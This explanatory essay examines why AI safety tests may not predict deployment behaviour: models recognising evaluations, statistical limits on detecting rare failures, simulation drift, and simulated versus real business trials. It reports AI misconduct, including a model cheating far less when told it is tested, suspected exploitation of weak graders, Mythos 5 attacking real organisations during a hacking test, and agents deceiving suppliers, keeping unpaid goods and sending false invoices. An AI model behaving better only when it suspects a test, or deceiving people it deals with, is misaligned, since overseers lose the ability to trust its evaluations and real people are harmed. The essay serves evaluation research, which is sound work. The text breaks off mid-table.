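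US regulators check a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised this procedure from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

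The cars would have kept passing however many laboratory tests were run. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted to the software more than a year after the researchers published these results.

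Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because much of its training, like a test, consists of artificial tasks that somebody scores.

### Two rates, and a test that measures one

Let $b_T$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it classifies its situation as a test, and $b_U$ the rate when it classifies its situation as real use. If the model correctly classifies every test, the tester measures only $b_T$.

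Recognition is rarely perfect. Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of test runs and mistakes a share $m$ of real conversations for tests. Then

$$\text{rate in tests} = r\,b_T + (1-r)\,b_U$$

$$\text{rate in use} = m\,b_T + (1-m)\,b_U$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (r-m)(b_U-b_T)$$

This assumes that the tests otherwise resemble real use and that the model always settles on one view or the other.

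Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.02% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations. A thousand test runs would probably show no failures. A million would give a precise estimate of the test rate, but the rate in real conversations would still be about 95 times higher.

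If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not match its behaviour in real use. A developer can prevent this by making tests indistinguishable from real use or by training the model to behave the same way in both. Researchers have measured recognition much more often than its effect on behaviour, and a high recognition rate alone does not show that a test result is wrong.

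### Telling a test from real use when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well nine models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be from a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

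*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

Whether a model classes a transcript as a test depends a good deal on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never classed transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where they came from. Both answers are reasonable if a benchmark consists of realistic work, so "the model knows it is a test" can mean more than one thing.

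Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation between tests and real use at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.2 read conversations and test runs from other copies of GPT-5.2 and label each as real or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. In its written reasoning, it cited obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The result depends on how artificial those tests looked as well as on the model's ability.

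Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. This makes $r-m$ in the formula almost zero, so even a model that behaved very differently when it thought it was being tested would have little chance to show that difference.

However, this was an easy case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an old model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the replies affects how real a conversation looks. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained even after the judges rewrote as many as the last nine messages. An outside researcher who replays one company's conversations through another company's model should check the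 recognition rate again.

All these figures come from asking the model directly whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound fails if a model conceals that it recognizes a test, and nobody has yet found a good way to rule that out.

### Mentioning it unprompted

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Williams and colleagues had a monitor search GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want to see.

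| GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every alignment test when asked, but it mentioned the test in at most about a quarter of runs. A developer who counts only the mentions will underestimate how often the model recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned a test in under 1% of runs, though there was no obvious sign that they were unaware of it.

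A steady rate of mentions of being tested is also weak reassurance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a rate similar to that of earlier models across about 4,100 automated investigations. Anthropic accepts that a sufficiently clever model could still hide its intentions, so it also examines the model's internal activity. One tool turns the model's internal numbers at a given token into a plain-language description, which another model reads alongside the transcript.

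This kind of examination gives higher figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

### How much behaviour changes

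The 43% figure does not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which readers need to adjust the other safety results. A model that recognises a test would count towards the 43% whether it writes a slightly more careful reply or abandons a plan to deceive the user.

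The most direct way to measure the effect is to change only what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The model worked on a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

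| Share of runs with cheating | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling Fable 5.2 in one sentence that it was being tested reduced its cheating by about four-fifths. The true difference between $b_T$ and $b_U$ could be larger, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without that sentence. If it suspected one in half of those runs, and suspicion had the same effect as being told, its cheating rate in the other half would have to be 61% to give an average of 34%.

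peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days and measured the effect on a single task, with the most blatant hint from an earlier set of experiments. The result for Fable 5.1 is also a reminder that a model can be told about a test and carry on much as before.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The lower rate may not mean that Fable 5.2 is more honest, because it also cheated on a public benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better at avoiding honeypots. One task is not enough to confirm this, but the possibility makes a falling cheating rate on honeypots hard to interpret.

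Another method is to compare the model's internal activity on text that looks like a test with its activity on text that does not, and to suppress the difference while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

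These experiments come closer to measuring $b_U$ before release, but the suppressed activity may include more than test awareness. Requests for help with a crime are common in safety tests, so the activity could also reflect ordinary wariness of suspicious requests. Suppressing that wariness would make a model more likely to help with misuse, even if it treated tests and real use alike.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal activity of its Sonnet 5 model largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Two months later, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. The effects differ between models and behaviours, so a modest effect in one release is poor evidence about the effect in the next.

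### When the model thinks nobody is real

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

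*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident at AISI by recreating it in simulation. Mythos 5 was in a test, but the people it was attacking were real. It often reasoned that they were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this.

The model also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The belief that nobody was real therefore can't explain all of its behaviour, and some of the written reasoning may have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a tester could dismiss any failure by claiming the model knew it was harmless.

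Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Improved training would also reduce misbehavior in deployment, but better recognition of tests might reduce it only during testing.

### Does it help that real use can look like a test?

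Some real conversations also resemble tests. Williams and colleagues say that in many of the production conversations GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would therefore also behave well in some real conversations.

At the measured rates, a model's tendency to mistake real conversations for tests gives little protection. If it mistakes 5% of them, the misbehaviour rate in use falls only from 2% to 1.9%. The protection would be greater if even a faint suspicion made the model behave well, but evaluators can't assume this without testing the model. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can also be more dangerous, as the AISI incident shows.

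### Making tests more realistic

The main response is to build tests from realistic material, such as real conversations, working files and ordinary tool errors, and to remove cues that no real task would contain. Simulated customers must be realistic too, because habits such as unusual politeness can reveal that they are simulated.

Testers can measure how often a model recognises a test instead of trusting their own impression of realism. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its safety results. The useful comparison is with real conversations. If a model flags both the benchmark and production traffic as tests 5% of the time, the benchmark is no more recognisable than the traffic. Testers have to repeat the check for each new model because it may detect cues that its predecessor missed.

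Rare, high-stakes situations are the hardest to simulate realistically. OpenAI can replay millions of ordinary chats, but a company has few records, if any, of an agent getting the chance to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to invent such scenarios, and invented scenarios are easier for a model to recognise as tests. Connecting a test to real systems would make it more convincing but risks another incident like AISI's. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

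Developers can also try to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published guidelines, and allows it to mention that it suspects a test. To check whether the training worked, a developer can run the same tasks with and without a statement that they are tests. Similar results would be encouraging, but a model that had already recognised the unlabelled tasks as tests would also produce them. The comparison is therefore most informative on tasks that the model usually takes for real use.

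## What a clean record says about rare failures and long runs

Even if a model behaves in a test exactly as it would in use, testers can miss failures that are too rare to appear in the trials or that appear only in longer runs.

### The 3/n bound

If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, a tester can set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

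$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could be anything below that, including zero.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, and a tester needs 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day.

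Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above about 0.003%, the lowest rate they expected to detect. The bound gives this rate for 100,000 conversations. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below this rate would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. No number of trials will reveal a failure if the simulator leaves out its cause.

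### Reliability that testing cannot establish

Aircraft engineers had this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

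Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate had fallen to 0.08% of inputs after six fixes. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft standard. The last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

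They also calculated what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer knows nothing else about the software, and it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, then

$$P(\text{no failure for a further time } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to trust the software. In one example, a tester wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000. Before starting the test, the tester would essentially have to believe already that the software will run that long without failing.

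Such a belief is hard to justify. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten highly reliable products out of ten. With no other information, the probability that the next one will also succeed after $n$ straight successes is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Here that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. Even this estimate assumes the next product is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long clean run before they can trust the repaired system. The same applies to retraining a language model to remove a fault.

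Systems that testers can run much faster than real time are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Chatbot developers can similarly save time by running thousands of simulated conversations at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But they point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

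A tester would expect three real failures among the 30 million conversations. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it also produces 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to separate the three real failures from them.

### How many miles are enough?

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars do cause deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

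Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that a car causes them no more often than human drivers do. This is why companies can now say much more about injuries than about deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in June 2026 that its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even having no such crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer, because cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 30% chance ($e^{-1.2}$) of the same record.

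Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes, according to Quartz (2026). This is strong evidence of safety on the mapped city streets where the cars operate, but the mileage is still below the 275 million miles needed to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

A researcher who had reanalysed the problem argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list, that Kalra and Paddock's question was unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many other precautions. The researcher thought it better to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence people already have, but still found strong claims hard to prove because the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

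### Repeats that add little evidence

The $n$ in $3/n$ is the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of test runs. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests and has a program reword each one 1,000 times. If the model's reply depends only on what the request is for, the 100,000 runs amount to 100 trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.003%.

In practice the wording usually makes some difference. If there are $k$ requests with $m$ versions each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for two versions of the same request, a standard estimate of the effective number of trials is

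$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ makes the 100,000 runs equivalent to about 990 independent ones. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate $\rho$, so the tester has to use a more common outcome, such as partial compliance. Testing new requests usually provides more information than rewording existing ones.

Repeated tests on a single device can also miss faults that affect only some devices. Suppose one robot arm in 20 leaves the factory with a faulty force sensor. Someone who tests only one of these robot arms has a 95% chance of missing the problem, no matter how many movements it makes.

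Dependence also weakens backup systems. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A developer who uses a second language model to check the first therefore has to measure how often both fail on the same case, and can't just multiply the two models' failure rates.

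### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A tester needs fewer trials if they run more of the dangerous cases and then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks a chatbot about medicine doses for children, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of those questions. That is one failure in 10 million conversations. A tester who samples conversations at random needs about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a tester who samples only questions about children's doses needs about 3,000.

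To get back to the overall rate, the tester weights each kind of conversation by its share of real use. If kind $s$ has share $w_s$ and failure rate $p_s$, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Ten failures in 10,000 dose questions would add $0.0001 \times 0.001$, or one in 10 million, to the total.

Oversampling depends on knowing how common the risky questions are in real use. If questions about children's doses are three times as common as the tester thinks, so are the failures. It also depends on knowing which questions are risky. Suppose the tester also runs 10,000 conversations on all other subjects and finds no failures. The upper bound on their failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the one in 10 million that dose questions add to the overall rate. Oversampling can measure a known danger with fewer tests, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

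When testers choose prompts because earlier models failed on them, they don't know how often such prompts come up in real use. To make forecasts from OpenAI's challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier models' scores on those prompts to the models' rates in real use. The forecasts assume that this relationship will hold for the next model.

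A developer can also try to forecast failures that no test has produced. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to write it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the reply, and the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one-in-100 chance.

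The forecast is reliable only if the trend continues. If a secret phrase makes the model misbehave, and no prompt in the sample comes close to it, the trend will not reveal the problem. The calculation also covers only the wordings of the harmful reply that the developer thought to check.

### Why long runs drift from the simulation

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose that at each step a simulated run has a 0.1% chance of departing from what would happen in the real system. The chance of at least one departure is then 63% over 1,000 steps ($1-0.999^{1000}$) and 95% over 3,000. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 steps, the chance at each step would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

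A difference between the simulation and reality does not always cause a failure. A simulated supplier might reply a day later than a real one would, and the agent might still place the same order. The outcome depends on whether later steps enlarge or shrink the difference.

In some systems, small differences grow exponentially. If a difference starts at $\delta$ and grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, it reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ at time

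$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Making $\delta$ ten times smaller adds only $\ln(10)/\lambda$, or about $2.3/\lambda$, to this time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second in dense traffic and the simulator places a car 1 mm from its true position, the error reaches 1 m after 13.8 seconds. With a starting error of 0.1 mm, it takes 18.4 seconds, which is only 4.6 seconds longer. The initial difference can be as small as a rounding error. A simulator of such a system may still predict averages over many runs, even though it can't predict how any single run will end.

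Feedback can shrink differences instead. Suppose each step of a drive adds 1 cm to a car's position error, and the software's steering halves the existing error. The total never exceeds 2 cm, however long the drive. If the existing error instead grew by 10% at each step, with the same 1 cm added, the total would be more than 11 m after 50 steps.

Steering corrects an error only if the software can detect the error and the car can respond, and a car on ice may not respond. A collision can also end the correction, and collisions caused much of the variation that Chance and colleagues found between runs in CARLA.

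For an agent, the equivalent of steering is checking external state. An agent that reads its bank balance before each order may notice an earlier mistake. If it relies only on its own notes, one wrong entry can affect every later order.

### Agents that work together

Interacting agents are harder to test because each one's output becomes another's input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote a guide for organisations that control all the agents involved. They call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment, because an agent may behave quite differently after several rounds of messages than it does at the start. But they warn that common shortcuts limit what the results show about deployment:

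- A short test may end before the agents have adapted to one another's strategies.
- Testing agents one at a time misses failures of the group. If all the agents use similar models, for example, the same input can make them all fail together.
- An agent that chooses well among a few tools in a test may choose badly when it has many.

Reid and colleagues also warn that a group's behaviour can be very sensitive to small changes. They consider an agent effectively a different one if a developer rewords its prompt or adds a tool. They suggest rewording prompts without changing the meaning to see whether the group behaves differently. For rare failures, they recommend breaking tools or inserting a malfunctioning agent rather than repeating the simulation many times under normal conditions.

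To allow for the remaining gap, they propose a *safety factor*. If the failure rate in simulation is $p$, the organisation plans for a rate of $p \times k$ in deployment, where $k$ is larger when it has less confidence in the simulation. The idea is useful, but after a clean test $p$ is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. The organisation should then multiply the $3/n$ bound instead. It is also hard to know how large the factor should be. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times OpenAI's forecast, so a factor of ten, which might have seemed cautious, would have been too small.

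A small real-world pilot can help check the factor. Reid and colleagues caution that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the full deployment, which can hide coordination problems between agents.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has run both simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather and season. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

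Early models often broke down over runs of this kind. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* describes how, in the original version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by emailing the FBI about a cybercrime that had not happened. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was finishing the simulated year with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. They still finish far below the roughly $63,000 that a good human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

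Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its low score may be partly due to this suspicion, which might not arise in a real shop.

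The real shop, Project Vend, opened in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small shop under the name Claudius. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them goods at a loss, including tungsten cubes, and at one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to a newer model and made other changes, such as adding an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and The Decoder reports that the shop began to make money. Because the companies changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the new model contributed.

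It would be easy to conclude from GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit and Claudius's real loss that the simulation is too easy. But the two experiments used models from different generations, and they differ in several other ways:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated buyers, some of whom demand refunds | Anthropic staff, who could bargain with the agent on Slack |
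| Products | Popular vending-machine goods | Also special orders, such as tungsten cubes |
| Bankruptcy | After more than ten days of unpaid fees | When the balance falls below zero |
| Restocking | The agent uses a software tool | People did the physical work |
| Management | One agent | One agent, later with an AI manager |
| Evidence | Average of several runs | One shop |

To isolate the effect of simulation, Andon Labs would have to run the same model in both settings, with the same instructions and rules and with customers who can bargain. The company has already used its experience with real machines to improve the simulation, adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2.

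The simulated balance also leaves out how the agent earned the money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which earned the most, kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier could sue over this. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours, and one, using Qwen 3.8, sent real strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The company voided the invoices immediately.

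Other real trials have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a promising first two weeks at a café in Stockholm. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 online businesses that three models had started with real money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
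| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. Over 77 hours, an agent that spends money to find customers can look worse than one that does nothing, even if it would earn more over a year.

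## Measuring whether a simulated pass holds in deployment

However many simulated runs a system passes, the $3/n$ bound limits its failure rate only inside the simulator. To say anything about deployment, a tester also needs to know how often a simulated pass turns out to be wrong. Zhan and colleagues call this the *false clearance risk* (FCR), the probability that a case fails in deployment given that it passed in simulation:

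$$\text{FCR} = P(\text{deployed fail}\mid\text{simulated pass})$$

A tester can estimate it by taking cases that passed in simulation, running the same cases on the real system and counting the failures.

### From simulated passes to a real failure rate

If every case either passes or fails in simulation, the deployed failure rate has two parts:

$$P(\text{deployed fail}) = P(\text{simulated pass})\times\text{FCR} + P(\text{simulated fail})\times P(\text{deployed fail}\mid\text{simulated fail})$$

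In the test-track study by Fremont and colleagues, 6.7% of the scenarios that passed in simulation and 62.5% of those that failed were unsafe on the track. If those rates applied to a set of scenarios of which 90% pass in simulation, the share that are unsafe in reality would be $0.9 \times 0.067 + 0.1 \times 0.625$, or about 12%. That is close to the simulated failure rate of 10%, but about half of the unsafe scenarios would have passed in simulation.

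The false clearance risk depends on how often the cases fail in reality as well as on the simulator. Suppose a simulator detects half of all real failures and passes every case that succeeds in reality. If 2% of cases fail in reality, 99% pass in simulation and about 1% of those passes are wrong. If 20% of cases fail in reality, 90% pass in simulation and about 11% of those passes are wrong. A false clearance rate measured on easy cases therefore can't be applied to hard ones.

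Overall agreement between simulation and reality is even less informative. If 2% of cases fail in reality, a simulator that passes everything agrees with reality 98% of the time without detecting any failures.

### A million simulated runs and 240 real ones

Suppose a system passes a million simulated runs without a failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million. The tester then repeats 240 of those runs on the real system, again without a failure, so the false clearance risk is below about 3/240, or 1.25%. Even if every case that fails in simulation also fails in deployment,

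$$P(\text{deployed fail}) \le 1\times 0.0125 + 0.000003\times 1 \approx 1.25\%$$

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be at least 90% confident that both hold. A billion simulated runs would leave the result at 1.25%, but 2,400 real trials without a failure would lower it to 0.125%. The same conclusion follows from Singh and colleagues' rule that a claim is no stronger than its weakest support.

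The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The 240 cases are a random sample of the simulated passes, and the simulated cases occur in the same proportions as in deployment.
- The trials are independent. If a fault depends entirely on the home, ten trials in each of 24 homes amount to only 24 trials, and the bound rises to about 12%.
- The real trials use the deployed system in its normal surroundings.
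- The real verdicts are correct.

### One command, four verdicts

SimVerity, the method Zhan and colleagues developed, runs the same scenario in a simulator and on real devices, then compares the verdicts on one stated property at one stated moment. Their main experiment used the SimuHome simulator and a real home running Home Assistant, a home-automation program. The simulator passed all 240 trials with smart lights on each of four properties, but the real lights did not:

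| Property | What counts as a pass | Real failures | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The change is in place when the command returns | 240 | 100% |
| Reported state | The software reports the right state at the chosen moment | 20 | 8.3% |
| Observable effect | The camera sees the right state at the chosen moment | 42 | 17.5% |
| Settled state | The light is right once it has had time to change | 0 | 0% |

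The camera recorded failures only after commands to turn a light off, and only in checks made within a quarter of a second. All 20 failures of reported state came from checks made after 0.05 seconds. The 17.5% failure rate therefore depends on the delays the researchers chose, and more checks at one second would have lowered it. The zero failure rate for settled state is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.25%.

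People don't mind if a lamp takes a fifth of a second to go out, but an agent that checks too early may conclude that its command failed and send it again. Some delays were much longer. When the researchers turned on a television without using the home software, the software continued to report it as off for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest measurements, and an agent that relied on the reported state could have been wrong for that long.

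The pattern was similar when a live agent chose the actions. In 32 trials, the camera recorded 12 failures and the software reported four, but every light eventually settled in the correct state.

### Evidence that has to qualify first

A camera check can also give a wrong result, so Zhan and colleagues tested the camera before each session. They measured the picture's brightness with the light on and with it off. The two readings had to differ by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the normal variation between frames. If there were several lights, switching one on or off had to affect its own part of the picture more than twice as much as its neighbour's.

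The researchers discarded two early sessions that failed these checks. At dusk the camera could not separate the lights from each other, and at midday it could not distinguish on from off clearly enough.

SimVerity abstains from judging any trial that lacks usable evidence. It excludes these trials from the false clearance rate but reports how many there were. Without that count, a tester could get a perfect result by dropping every trial that was hard to observe. Suppose 200 of 240 trials pass and SimVerity abstains on the other 40. The 200 passes give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but if all 40 unjudged trials had failed, the rate would be 17%. The lower figure is reasonable only if the evidence went missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

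The agent also has to behave the same way in both settings, or the comparison mixes the agent's own variation with the simulator's error. One simple agent took the specified action in only 23 of 32 trials, did something else in six and did nothing in three, so the researchers did not calculate a false clearance rate for it. In a separate simulated experiment, the same kind of agent reached a 100% match after a change to both the model and the service that ran it, so the experiment does not show which change made the difference.

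### Forecasts locked in advance

If false clearances follow a pattern, a developer could predict which simulated passes to distrust. Zhan and colleagues sorted their earlier trials into groups by property, type of command and chain of devices. If $k$ of the $n$ passes in a group had failed in the real home, they forecast a risk of

$$\frac{k+0.5}{n+1}$$

for similar cases. Three failures in nine passes, for example, give a forecast of 35%. The added half keeps a group with no failures from getting a forecast of zero.

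They locked the forecasts before testing them on a door sensor that controls a lamp, a chain of devices they had not yet measured physically. The passes in this test came from the real home software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test covers only the step from virtual to physical devices, which is part of the gap between a simulator and a home.

The researchers evaluated each forecast by its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. The camera recorded failures in seven of the first 36 trials and in 31 of a second set of 96.

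| Forecast | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
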